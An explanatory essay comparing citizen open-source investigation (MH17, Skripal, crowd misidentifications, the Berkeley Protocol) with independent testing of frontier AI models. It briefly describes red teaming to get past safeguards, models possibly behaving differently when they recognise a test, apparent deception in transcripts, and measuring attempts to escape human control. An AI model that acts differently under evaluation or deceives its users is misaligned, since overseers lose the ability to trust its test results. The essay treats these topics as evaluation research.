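# What citizen investigators' track record teaches about independent third-party AI evaluation

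## Open-source investigation and outside testing of AI models

Open-source investigation means establishing facts from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as social media posts, videos, satellite images, company registries and local newspapers. It is unrelated to open-source software. Its best-known practitioner is Bellingcat, a collective that Eliot Higgins founded in 2014. Bellingcat became known for tracing the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people who don't work for its developer and have no contract to reach the developer's conclusions. Much of this testing covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

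Open-source investigation and outside testing of AI models developed separately, but people in both fields make claims about powerful organisations from the outside. An investigator may conclude that an army shelled a market, or a researcher that a company's model will help plan a cyberattack. In both cases the organisation usually has better information than its critic and may have reasons to deny the claim. Investigators have a longer public record of handling this situation, well and badly, so it is worth examining which of their habits apply to AI testing.

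### How an investigation proceeds

Nieman Reports' *Open-Source Journalism in a Wired World*, by a Bellingcat staff member, limits the method to publicly available material, such as a clip on Telegram or a holiday photo on TripAdvisor. Leaked documents and interviews don't count, however valuable, because readers can't access them themselves. Hobbyists with time and patience did much of the early work. Detailed satellite images now cost hundreds or even tens of dollars, and newsrooms such as the BBC and The New York Times have their own open-source teams.

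Suppose a mining company announces that a storm on the night of 9 May burst its waste pond and turned a river orange, but a resident insists that the river had changed colour days before.

The investigator first searches in the local language for the names of the river and the town, and finds a twenty-second phone video that someone uploaded to a fishing group on 10 May. She preserves it immediately, because the owner or the platform may delete it. She saves the file and the page around it, notes the web address and the time she saved it, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Then she works out where the camera stood, which investigators call geolocation. The video shows a footbridge with three arches, a water tower and a bend in the river, and she compares these with maps and satellite images until only one stretch of water fits, a kilometre below the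 pond.

Dating the video is harder. The upload date shows only the latest it could have been filmed. In the video, a petrol station behind the bridge has half a roof. A satellite image from 2 May shows no roof and one from 8 May shows a finished roof, so the video was filmed between those days, before the storm. If she also needed the hour, she could use shadows. A three-metre lamp post with a three-metre shadow means the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. In that place and week, this happens at most twice a day, and the direction of the shadow shows which time it was.

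Next, she looks for corroboration from independent sources. Five reposts of the same clip count as one source. A satellite image from 7 May showing discoloured water below the pond counts as a second, because it does not depend on the person who filmed the clip. Finally, she publishes her result and how she reached it, including links, archived copies, coordinates, and stills with the matching features marked. Her evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that the river was orange at that bridge by 8 May, but it does not show that the company knew.

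Journalists call the principle behind that last step "show your work". According to Nieman Reports, the hope is that readers who open the same materials and follow the same steps will reach the same conclusions. But a single image rarely tells the whole story, and once a platform removes a post, a sceptical reader may have only the journalist's word that it existed.

### What an AI evaluation is

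An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, described its methods in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In the simplest kind of evaluation, the model answers a set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote. Another kind gives the model a task, such as "capture the flag", in which it must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. These tasks are easy to score because the model either produces the text or doesn't. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or get past its safeguards. The most laborious kind is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

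A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A language model on its own only produces text, so the scaffold runs the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. A score on a test that uses a scaffold therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the same model may score differently with a different one.

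Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into drawing out a model's best performance or the behaviour of interest. Evaluators may reword prompts, improve the scaffold, train the model further on similar tasks, switch off safeguards, or adjust settings such as temperature, which governs how varied the outputs are. A low score means little without that effort, because the model may succeed after a more serious attempt. Evaluators can also overstate what a model can do if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for refining prompts and for scoring. Even with these precautions, it called its results a snapshot and thought the science too young to certify any system as safe.

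### Who tests, and how much they can see

An AI model can be tested by its developer, by a contractor the developer hires, or by independent outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls these first-party, second-party and third-party evaluation. It supports third-party evaluation partly because thousands of people are willing to do the work, and no internal team is that large. Outsiders also come from more places and disciplines than a developer's staff, which helps them notice what the staff missed, and they have no commercial tie to the result.

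Outside assessment is not always clearly distinct from contract work. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, as one of its outside assessors. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that this looks a lot like contract work.

How much an evaluator can see is separate from whom she works for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access to the model by depth in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

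| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the product that the public uses | Safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, usage limits restrict the number of runs, and any warning comes after release |
| Black-box | Send prompts before release and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Prompts can cover only a sliver of possible inputs, so results lean heavily on elicitation |
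| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model on chosen data | A leak could expose details of the design |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal states, and retrain it toward a chosen objective | The risk of theft or reverse engineering is greatest |

Besides depth of access, an evaluator needs time and information, such as details of the training data and the company's own test results. Charnock and colleagues combine depth and information into three levels: black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2), and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both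 from 2025, got one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests or rerun ones that broke.

Some outside evaluators test models by invitation, with more access than the public has but less than someone working inside the company. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets them apply their own methods. The nonprofit evaluator METR received more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models.

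The deepest arrangement is embedding, in which a company gives outsiders access similar to that of its own staff. The argument for it is that some risks never show up in tests of the finished model. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and prompting the model can't show whether the company's monitoring would catch misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI's November programme offers assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including training data, source code and monitoring systems, but this falls short of employee-like access, as Transluce,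 one of the participants, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### What the two practices share and where they part

Citizen investigators and independent AI evaluators cannot issue subpoenas, search offices or impose fines. A police force or regulator can sometimes ask the public to trust a conclusion because of who reached it, but these outsiders have to persuade people who have no reason to take their word. They do this mostly by showing their material and reasoning so that others can check them. This is the main reason to expect the habits of one field to be useful in the other, though four differences limit how far they transfer.

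Citizen investigators often work from public evidence, such as a satellite image of a mining company's pond, which they can examine without the company's consent. Evaluators of a closed AI model need its developer's permission, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can close the account of anyone who tests it. Bommasani and colleagues found that terms of service often prohibit safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or even legal action. Evaluators of models with downloadable weights are in a position much closer to the investigators'. Greater access does not end evaluators' dependence on the developer and in one respect deepens it, because a company that opens its files will want a say over what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators published their main conclusions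 about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but readers still cannot retrace its reasoning. Investigators also withhold material, such as graphic footage or the faces of people who have not been charged, but usually by their own choice.

A past event, such as the river turning orange by 8 May, is also fixed, whereas a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A single transcript is therefore evidence that a behaviour can occur, but little evidence of how often. Suppose a model does something alarming in 2% of runs. A second researcher who makes 50 runs has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of never seeing it, and might report in good faith that the finding did not replicate. With 200 runs, the chance drops below 2%. The model may also have changed between the two tests.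 *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Replication requires continued access to the same version, which the developer also controls. A version tested before release may even differ from the one the public receives.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Investigators also deal with deception, such as staged videos and forged documents, but the petrol station's roof was there before the investigator took an interest in it. An evaluator studies behaviour that the model produces in response to a situation she created, and the model may detect signs that the situation is artificial. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern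 about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected either good conduct or awareness of the test.

The last difference is who settles an argument. Courts have tested investigators' findings, and investigators have adapted to the courts. In Open Society Foundations' *Q&A*, Higgins recalled lawyers asking, eight or nine years earlier, how anyone would get the physical evidence behind an online video. Bellingcat has since built a process specifically for international courts and shared material on Ukraine with the International Criminal Court. In court, the other side can attack the evidence, and a judge must then decide what it proves.

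AI evaluation has no equivalent forum, and it may not be ready for one. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. OpenAI replied to critics of its programme that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). There are some rules about the conditions of testing, such as the EU code and the voluntary standard AEF-1. They cover what an evaluator should receive, but not who decides whether her findings are correct.

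As of late 2026, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and, in biology, SecureBio do most of the independent evaluation that involves privileged access. This year METR has tested unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. Academics and unaffiliated researchers mostly work with the same access as any customer, so their position is the closest to that of an open-source investigator.

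## What open-source investigators got right and wrong

Most open-source findings never get a thorough check, so an investigator's confidence is weak evidence that a finding is right. A better test is to compare what volunteers published with what later investigators found once they had search powers, laboratories and witnesses. The destruction of flight MH17 allows that comparison in unusual detail, because police from several countries worked on it for more than eight years and judges examined the evidence.

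### How volunteers traced the launcher

The missile hit MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. The Ukrainian army was fighting separatists there who called their territory the Donetsk People's Republic. Pictures soon appeared online showing a Buk launcher, a tracked vehicle that fires anti-aircraft missiles, crossing separatist territory on a trailer behind a white Volvo truck.

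Volunteers started by working out where these pictures had been taken. Dutch prosecutors later described some of this work in court, in the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020). On the day of the crash, somebody posted a photograph of a smoke trail on Twitter. Bellingcat and others used landmarks in the photograph to work out where the trail began, and all of them placed it south of the town of Snizhne. A video posted the next day showed a launcher with one missile missing. Russia's Ministry of Defence placed the video in a city under Ukrainian control, citing an address on a billboard. Bellingcat placed it at an intersection in separatist-held Luhansk. On 24 July, three days after the ministry's press conference, Bellingcat pointed to a resident's sharper photograph of the same billboard, which showed no such address. The ministry also released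 satellite images, which Bellingcat later disputed.

Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (November 2014) made claims of different strength. The team said there was "undeniable" evidence that separatists had a Buk on 17 July and took it from Donetsk to Snizhne, where they unloaded it about three hours before the crash. The team "believed" that the same launcher had been in a convoy from the Russian city of Kursk, the base of the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, and saw "strong evidence" that the Russian military had supplied the launcher.

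Investigators made the link to the brigade using videos and photographs that Russians had taken of the convoy in June. One launcher in the convoy carried a three-digit number with an unreadable middle digit, so they called it 3x2. Bellingcat's *The lost digit* (2016) explains that even the full number would not have identified the vehicle, because each of Russia's Buk brigades could have a launcher with that number, so the investigators also had to identify the convoy. Most of its vehicles came from the 2nd battalion of the 53rd Brigade, and research into individual soldiers pointed to the same battalion.

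Official investigators later agreed with Bellingcat about the brigade, but not about the vehicle's battalion. In *MH17* (2016), a report on possible suspects and witnesses, Bellingcat judged that soldiers of the 1st and 3rd battalions probably had no involvement. The Joint Investigation Team, made up of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, placed the vehicle in the 3rd battalion. In its *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023), it explained that the first digit of the vehicle's number, 3x2, stands for the battalion, even though the vehicle travelled with those of the 2nd. It's still unclear who was inside, because some chat records pointed to soldiers of the 3rd battalion and one witness named two officers of the 2nd. But Bellingcat had largely ruled people out because the vehicle travelled with the 2nd battalion,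 which was much weaker reasoning than it had used to identify the brigade.

### What the official investigators established for themselves

The prosecutors acknowledged the help of online researchers but repeated their work. In July 2017 someone emailed the police a photograph of the launcher on its trailer, with the subject line "Buk M Makeevka" and no data about the time or place. The police published it that October and asked for help. Bellingcat soon reported that the photographer had been on Illicha Avenue in Donetsk, near a hairdresser's at number 78, not in Makiivka, the city named in the subject line. The police identified the same location through their own search of public sources.

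Then they did several things that Bellingcat could not have done. Dutch meteorologists calculated from the light that, if the date was 17 July, the photograph was taken between 08.48 and 09.32. During that period, the phones of two men escorting the launcher connected to masts on Illicha Avenue. In a tapped call at 09.08, one of them said that he and the Buk had arrived in Donetsk, and told somebody beside him to stop in the left lane. The photograph shows the launcher and an escort van in the two leftmost lanes. In 2015, two years before the public saw the photograph, three witnesses had described the launcher in the left lane, so the photograph could not have shaped their memories.

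The police also went further in identifying the vehicle. Bellingcat had argued that the launcher in Ukraine matched the one in the convoy, and the police checked whether any other launcher matched too. They listed 15 features, such as damage, markings and one road wheel without spokes, and tested the wheel with 3D scans and simulated shadows. According to the Dutch-language report of the Joint Investigation Team (2023), they then gathered about 1.3 million images that might show Russian or Ukrainian Buk systems. Software picked out 463,584 that might contain a launcher of this type, and people looked at every one. Of these, 2,481 showed such a launcher, and none showed a different vehicle with the same combination of features. Launcher 3x2 had 14 of the 15 features. The fifteenth was the remains of a painted-over or sanded-off number, which fitted the position and shape of the final "2" in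 3x2's number.

Physical evidence established that a Buk missile had hit the aircraft. Pathologists recovered a bow-tie-shaped fragment from the body of a crew member, and investigators found a green lump of metal in the groove of a cockpit window. Both matched parts of a Buk. The defence objected that the fragment weighed only 5.7 grams, when such pieces weigh 8.1 grams before an explosion. But after a test explosion, some of them weighed 2.5 grams.

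A picture of a launcher doesn't show who sent for it. The case against individual separatists rested mainly on tapped phone calls, which Ukrainian intelligence had supplied, as Meduza's *Flight MH17 trial concludes with guilty verdicts and sorrow* (2022) noted. Bellingcat deserves credit for locating important images quickly and for pointing to the right brigade years before the police announced it, but it did not prove the cause of the crash or the guilt of the men the court convicted.

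### The Hague judgment and the ruling against Russia

In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted Igor Girkin, Sergei Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and of causing the MH17 crash, and sentenced them to life imprisonment in their absence. It acquitted Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant who had sent lawyers. In the summary they read out, the judges explained how they had dealt with images from the internet (*Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022).

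The court accepted photographs and videos as evidence, but only after they had been checked. For the photographs of the smoke trail taken from the town of Torez, investigators had interviewed the photographer, examined the camera and memory card for tampering, and checked the time against the weather. Investigators also found two photographs online whose author nobody had identified, and the court used them because the landscape placed the camera in a block of flats in Snizhne. Each set of photographs showed only the direction of the smoke trail from the camera, but the two lines of sight crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images of a field there showed scorched ground and wide tracks that had not been there on 16 July. Experts checked where and when the videos of the launcher were filmed and looked for signs of manipulation, and the court ordered further examination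 of one video and one photograph. The experts found no tampering.

The material from Ukraine's security service, the SBU, presented another problem, since Ukraine was a party to the war and had an interest in the outcome. Pulatov's lawyers argued that the prosecutors had simply followed the SBU. The judges disagreed, because the prosecutors had said so whenever they used SBU material, and this had led them to verify it. Tests of the phone calls revealed no sign of forgery. The phones had also moved along the same route as the launcher in the videos, which would have been hard for anyone to arrange afterwards. Pulatov claimed that the speakers had staged the calls to mislead the enemy. The court found this "totally implausible", because a launcher did drive where the speakers said it would.

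Some of the accused had suggested outside court that somebody had faked the evidence. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much material, of so many kinds, so quickly and without leaving a trace. In *The MH17-judgment*, their note on the case, the Dutch lawyers van Oosten and Moerdijk (2023) stress the judges' cumulative reasoning that each kind of evidence was strong by itself and that all of it together left no reasonable doubt.

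An AI developer that disputes an outsider's finding is in a similar position to Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, in the MH17 case. Almaz-Antey knew more about the weapon than anyone else involved, but it also had an interest in the result because it was under sanctions over MH17. It argued for a different launch site. The judges did not dismiss its findings merely because of that interest, but said it would have to substantiate them in a "completely clear, transparent and verifiable manner". The court gave its calculations no weight because Dutch and Belgian experts could not reproduce them.

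The court also distinguished between being linked to the weapon and being guilty. Dubinskiy initiated the launcher's arrival and directed its transport, and Kharchenko organised its escort and guard. The court could not prove that Girkin, the separatists' military commander, knew about the launcher before it fired, although it considered this highly plausible. It held him responsible because he had authority over such weapons and accepted their use. Pulatov knew that the launcher was coming and saw it in Snizhne on the day, but the judges found no evidence that he contributed to its use or could have prevented it. An open-source investigator might well have linked all four men to the launcher in one diagram and treated them alike.

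Some questions remained open. The court found that the launcher came from Russia with a crew, but the investigators, not the court, concluded that it belonged to the 53rd Brigade. Nobody has established who gave the order to fire, or why. The investigators suspended their work in 2023, and in the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023) a senior prosecutor conceded that the evidence against further suspects did not meet the standard for individual criminal liability.

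Other people had been less cautious. In July and September 2022, Twitter posts named four soldiers from the 2nd battalion, with photographs, and claimed they had shot down the aircraft. The Joint Investigation Team obtained the material behind the posts, including a personnel list from 2015 and passport information, and found no indications that any of the four was involved. The accusers had used the list to decide who fired the missile, when it could only show who served in the brigade.

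In a case brought by the Netherlands, another court, the European Court of Human Rights, held the Russian state responsible on 9 July 2025 for the downing of Flight MH17 and the deaths. It also found that Russia had failed to investigate properly, had withheld cooperation, had added to the families' suffering with its denials, and had given them no legal remedy. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025), the court had yet to decide on damages.

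### The Skripal suspects and the al-Werfalli warrant

Another well-known success followed the March 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British police charged two Russians who had travelled under the names Petrov and Boshirov. Within weeks of the charges, Bellingcat and the Russian outlet The Insider identified them as Alexander Mishkin and Anatoliy Chepiga, officers of Russian military intelligence. British police gave the same names in 2021. The identification was right, but much of it relied on leaked Russian databases and passport files, so it was not strictly open-source work. Russia has not handed the men over, and they have not been tried. Bellingcat has since faced reprisals for its work.

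In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander suspected of killing or ordering the killing of 33 people in seven incidents in the Benghazi area. The prosecutor relied heavily on execution videos from social media. Judges can issue a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, a far lower standard than a conviction requires. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, before any defence lawyer could contest the videos at trial.

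### Innocent people accused

Amateurs who tried to name the attacker after a bombing or a shooting have a much worse record. *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, written by Bellingcat staff and republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, mentions cases from Boston, Allen and Bondi Junction. In these cases, people picked the wrong man because he shared the attacker's name or looked like him.

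Two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Reddit users searched photographs of the crowd for men with bags. When the FBI released pictures of two suspects, some users thought one of them looked like a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. Others claimed on Twitter that police radio had named him, and journalists repeated the claim. The student had nothing to do with the bombing. His family, who were still looking for him, received a flood of abuse, and his body was found days later. The *New York Post* had meanwhile put two other innocent young men on its front page. *Sedition Hunters* (Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) counts four misidentifications in Boston.

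In May 2023, a gunman murdered eight people at a shopping mall in Allen, Texas. His name, Mauricio Garcia, is common, and people who searched for it online spread pictures of other men with the same name. News organisations made the same mistake, and one of the men later sued several of them for presenting his photograph as the killer's.

In April 2024, a man stabbed six people to death in a shopping centre at Bondi Junction in Sydney. Before police had named anybody, users of X wrongly identified the attacker as a 20-year-old university student who looked a little like him. Some of them seized on the fact that the student was Jewish. The student's name trended on X, and the next morning the Seven Network, a national broadcaster, repeated it on air. He received a great deal of abuse. Seven later apologised and reached a settlement with him.

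Brown University was involved again in December 2025, when a gunman killed two students there. Police released video of a man walking near the scene, and online sleuths decided that his build and gait matched those of a Palestinian student. Then pages about the student disappeared from the university's website. Universities do this to protect people from harassment, but his accusers treated it as confirmation. Accounts with very large followings repeated the claim, and the student received death threats for days. The killer was a 48-year-old former graduate student. A Reddit user had helped the police find him by describing a grey Nissan with Florida plates that he had seen the man use. The Reddit user was also an amateur posting online, but he reported something he had seen himself and the police could check it.

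A resemblance is poor evidence of identity. Suppose only one adult in 10,000 looks enough like the man in a blurred video to pass for him. In a city of four million adults, 400 people would pass, and at most one of them is the attacker. Searching more profiles increases the chance of finding a match, but it doesn't make any given match more likely to be the right man. The accusations themselves gave Brown a reason to remove the web pages, so the pages' absence was not independent corroboration.

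### Seven common faults

The Bellingcat staff set out seven faults in open-source research, in no order of gravity:

1. Leaving out the original source. During the war in Ukraine, many "aggregator" accounts reposted Telegram videos without links, so nobody could trace them or recover data that the first upload might have kept.
2. Cheerleading for a cause. Researchers accept whatever supports their side and stop mentioning their doubts.
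3. Failing to archive posts before they disappear.
4. Lacking context. In December 2023 sleuths took a private flight from California to Toronto as a sign that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was about to join Toronto's team. The passenger was a Canadian businessman.
5. Misusing tools or misreading their results. One user mistook clouds in a satellite image for the damage from a missile strike.
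6. Editing footage. Watermarks interfere with searches for the original, and a music track can bury evidence. Bellingcat once worked out where gunfire had come from by using the sound in a video.
7. Racing to be first. The staff put the misidentifications under this heading.

The list reflects practitioners' experience and does not show how often each fault occurs. Missing links, missing archives and edited footage mostly make the work harder for others to check later. A researcher could avoid all three and still accuse the wrong person. GIJN does not expect researchers to avoid mistakes altogether, but asks them to correct mistakes openly and quickly.

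### The Sedition Hunters

Large online crowds don't always behave as the one in Boston did. After more than 2,000 supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the FBI asked the public to help identify them. A community formed on Twitter around the hashtag #SeditionHunters, and its work contributed to many arrests and court cases.

Yu and colleagues collected 321,662 English-language tweets with that hashtag, posted by 65,282 users over a year, and about 1.17 million replies. They used software to sort the text into topics, read at least 100 tweets from each topic they discuss, and mapped who retweeted or mentioned whom.

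Only about 8% of the tweets were original, and the rest were retweets. In the retweet network, 63% of accounts were linked to just one other account, while fewer than 2% were linked to more than ten. About 30,000 accounts, nearly half the network, had retweeted the main @SeditionHunters account, which never retweeted anybody. So a few people did most of the sorting and made the composite pictures of suspects, which thousands of others passed on. Members tracked their targets in shared spreadsheets and on websites, one of which mapped more than 8,000 videos in chronological order.

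They also had a rule against naming suspects on social media, and on many of their posters they asked anyone who recognised a suspect to contact the FBI instead. The creator of a face-recognition site for the investigation kept it from linking faces to names. Yu and colleagues read this as evidence that the community had learned from earlier mistakes, but they add that nobody enforced the rule and that a crowd that depends on so few accounts is an easy target for disinformation.

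The study measures participation and provides little evidence about accuracy. By June 2022 the authorities had made more than 840 arrests over the attack, but Yu and colleagues do not report how many began with the community's work, or how many wrong names its members sent to the FBI. The rule against public naming makes this harder to find out, because a wrong tip that stays with the police leaves no public trace, though it does far less harm than a wrong name on Twitter.

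### Why nobody can compute an error rate

To calculate how often open-source investigators are wrong, we would need to know how many conclusions they reached and how many were false. Courts confirm only some of the correct conclusions, and journalists report only some of the serious errors. Suppose a community names 1,000 people and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If courts confirm 300 of the correct names and journalists report 10 of the wrong ones, an observer sees 10 errors in 310 cases, or about 3%. If courts confirm only 100 and journalists report 80 errors, the observer sees 80 errors in 180 cases, or about 44%, even though the community's actual error rate is still 10%.

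The cases that get a later check are not typical either. Police investigated MH17 for eight years because 298 people died. They would not do that to check where an ordinary video was filmed. It is also unclear how to count mistakes. The accusation at Bondi Junction was one mistaken identification, but many people made or repeated it.

Abandoned leads are the hardest to count, because a volunteer who spends an evening on the wrong town and then drops the idea has no reason to publish anything. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service, which prosecuted the MH17 case, did describe some of its dead ends. One was a tapped call shortly before the crash, in which a man told a separatist commander that a "bird" was flying towards him. It sounded like the warning that led to the launch, but MH17 had passed the caller's phone mast two minutes earlier, and another airliner was in the area. The call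 also ended less than a minute before the launch, and a crew needs at least two and a half minutes to bring a Buk from standby to full readiness. The prosecutors found no evidence that the message ever reached the crew. They also told the court that a magistrate had rejected one anonymous witness's statement, and had rejected part of another's after phone data placed that second witness somewhere else. Few volunteer groups publish disclosures like these, which let outsiders see how an investigation treats evidence that would have helped its case.

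### What separated the successes from the failures

Without an error rate, we can only compare cases that became known because they ended very well or very badly. Still, some of the differences between them are large.

Whether outsiders could check a claim mattered more than how quickly it was made, although GIJN puts much of the blame on haste. Bellingcat correctly located the Luhansk video within days. It could work quickly because a location is easy to check. Critics can look at the same intersection and see whether the billboard, the buildings and the road match. People outside the police have no similar way to check a claim that a blurred figure is a particular student. The Bondi Junction accusers could have spent a month comparing faces without getting any closer to the truth.

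The well-founded identifications also involved a search for alternatives. In the launcher comparison, the important result was that no other vehicle in 2,481 images had the same features. The people who accused the students in Boston and Sydney stopped looking once they found a likeness. An AI evaluator can make the same mistake with a transcript in which a model appears to deceive its user. A misread instruction or a broken tool may explain the transcript just as well, so somebody has to test those explanations too.

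Going from a vehicle to a unit to a person required new evidence at each step, and the last step was a large one. Bellingcat did best with places and vehicles, and its case was weaker when it tried to say which soldiers mattered. The people who named four soldiers on Twitter went further, relying on a staff list. In the MH17 case, even investigators with wiretaps could not identify the missile crew.

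The Sedition Hunters tried to identify individuals, so caution about naming people does not rule out trying to identify them. They used their posters to direct names to the FBI, which could check them against evidence the public did not have. In Boston, the crowd published the missing student's name without waiting for such a check, and his family had to deal with the consequences.

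## The verification standards investigators wrote

The Sedition Hunters' rule against naming suspects was informal. Investigators who want courts to use their findings need more detailed rules, and human rights lawyers have helped them write several sets. The most general is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published an advance edition in 2020 and the final edition in 2022.

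### Who wrote the Berkeley Protocol, and why

The Center began the work in 2009, when it brought together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists. More than 150 consultations followed, and people from the International Criminal Court, Bellingcat and the Syrian Archive attended the workshops. The United Nations already had protocols for investigating suspicious deaths and torture but nothing similar for online material, and investigators were handling it however they thought best. International investigators often depend on such material because they arrive long after the crime or a government won't let them in. If they cannot show a court where a video came from and who has handled it since, prosecutors may be unable to use it.

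The Protocol contains fourteen principles in three groups. The professional principles are accountability, competency, objectivity, legality and security awareness. Accountability means keeping records good enough for investigators to answer questions about them in court, and objectivity includes working with several hypotheses at once. The methodological principles are accuracy, data minimisation, preservation and security by design. Minimisation and preservation conflict in practice, because investigators should collect no more than they need but may have only minutes to save a post before it disappears. The ethical principles are dignity, humility, inclusivity, independence and transparency. Humility includes admitting mistakes and calling in experts. Transparency here means not deceiving people, although investigators may use false identities online for their own safety.

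The drafters did not recommend particular software because it would soon be out of date. They divided an investigation into six phases, which investigators may repeat as new material turns up.

### One video through the six phases

Suppose that on 3 March a clip spreads online with the caption "Jet bombs flour mill".

An investigator begins with online inquiry, which means searching for material and monitoring accounts that may post more. She first writes down her question, choosing "What damaged the mill?" over "Who bombed the mill?", which assumes it was bombed. She searches in the local languages for "air strike" but also for "fire" and "gas explosion", tries several search engines, and logs the searches that led to useful material. She finds three posts of the clip. These steps guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects, and against mistaking the top search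 results for everything that exists. Some abuses barely appear online. For instance, women who share a phone with male relatives may not post about sexual violence.

She then makes a preliminary assessment of what to save. She asks whether the clip is relevant, looks reliable at first sight, is likely to be removed, and is safe to download, and what legal duties she takes on by keeping it. The clip shows a body, so the platform may well delete it, and she saves it immediately and leaves her doubts for later. An investigator who skips this step may lose important evidence or fill her drives with strangers' private data that nobody will review.

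During collection she saves the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page, which the drafters treat as the minimum for use in court. She also saves the video file, the comments and the upload details, and records her own name, her computer's network address and any false identity she used. With only a screenshot, she could not later show where the clip came from or what surrounded it.

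She then computes the clip's hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. With the common function SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long, however large the file. The word "hello" produces a code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" produces one beginning 185f8db3. If she recomputes the clip's hash in five years and gets the same code, she can show that nobody has altered the file since she saved it. Older hash functions have failed, so she needs one that specialists still trust. The hash can't show whether the clip was faked or altered before she saved it.

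Preservation keeps the file usable and unaltered for years. The investigator stores the original separately and analyzes a working copy. The Protocol cites information technology experts' rule of keeping at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with one copy in another place. Storage decays, so somebody should regularly recompute the hashes of a random sample of files.

This phase also includes the chain of custody, which Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* (2019), define as information linking everyone who has possessed the content and showing how long each person had it. For the mill video it might look like this:

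| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 16.05 | First investigator | Saved the clip and computed its hash, which began 9f3a |
| 3 March, 16.30 | Outside archive | Received a copy and got the same hash |
| 6 March, 09.10 | Second investigator | Made a working copy and brightened it, giving a new hash that began c07b |
| 1 September, 11.00 | Outside archive | Rechecked the original and got 9f3a again |

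The brightened copy does no harm, because the log records why its hash differs. If the original's hash had changed and the investigator had not logged a reason, a defence lawyer could suggest tampering. The outside archive matters because an investigator who held the only file and the only record of its hash could replace both.

Verification consists of separate checks on the source, the file and the content. To check the source, she looks at who posted the clip and what that person could have known. The earliest copy she can find went up at 14.20 on the account of a mechanic who has posted from the town for years. She can't be sure it was the first, because people may have shared the clip in private chats before then. To check the file, she looks for signs of editing and for metadata, such as the date and place a camera records. Platforms often strip metadata, so she may learn little. To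 check the content, she matches the silos and a minaret to satellite images. An image from 10.40 that morning shows the mill's roof intact, and one from the next day shows a hole.

A clip can pass one of these checks and fail another. Mehandru and Koenig list misattribution, staging and technical manipulation among the most common problems. A misattributed clip is real footage labeled with the wrong date or place, so the file is unaltered but the content check exposes the error. Manipulation may leave traces in the file. A staged scene is harder to catch because the file may be unedited and the place correct, so the investigator depends mostly on what she can learn about the source. But an unreliable source doesn't prove that a video is fake, since a propagandist may post a genuine one that others can verify.

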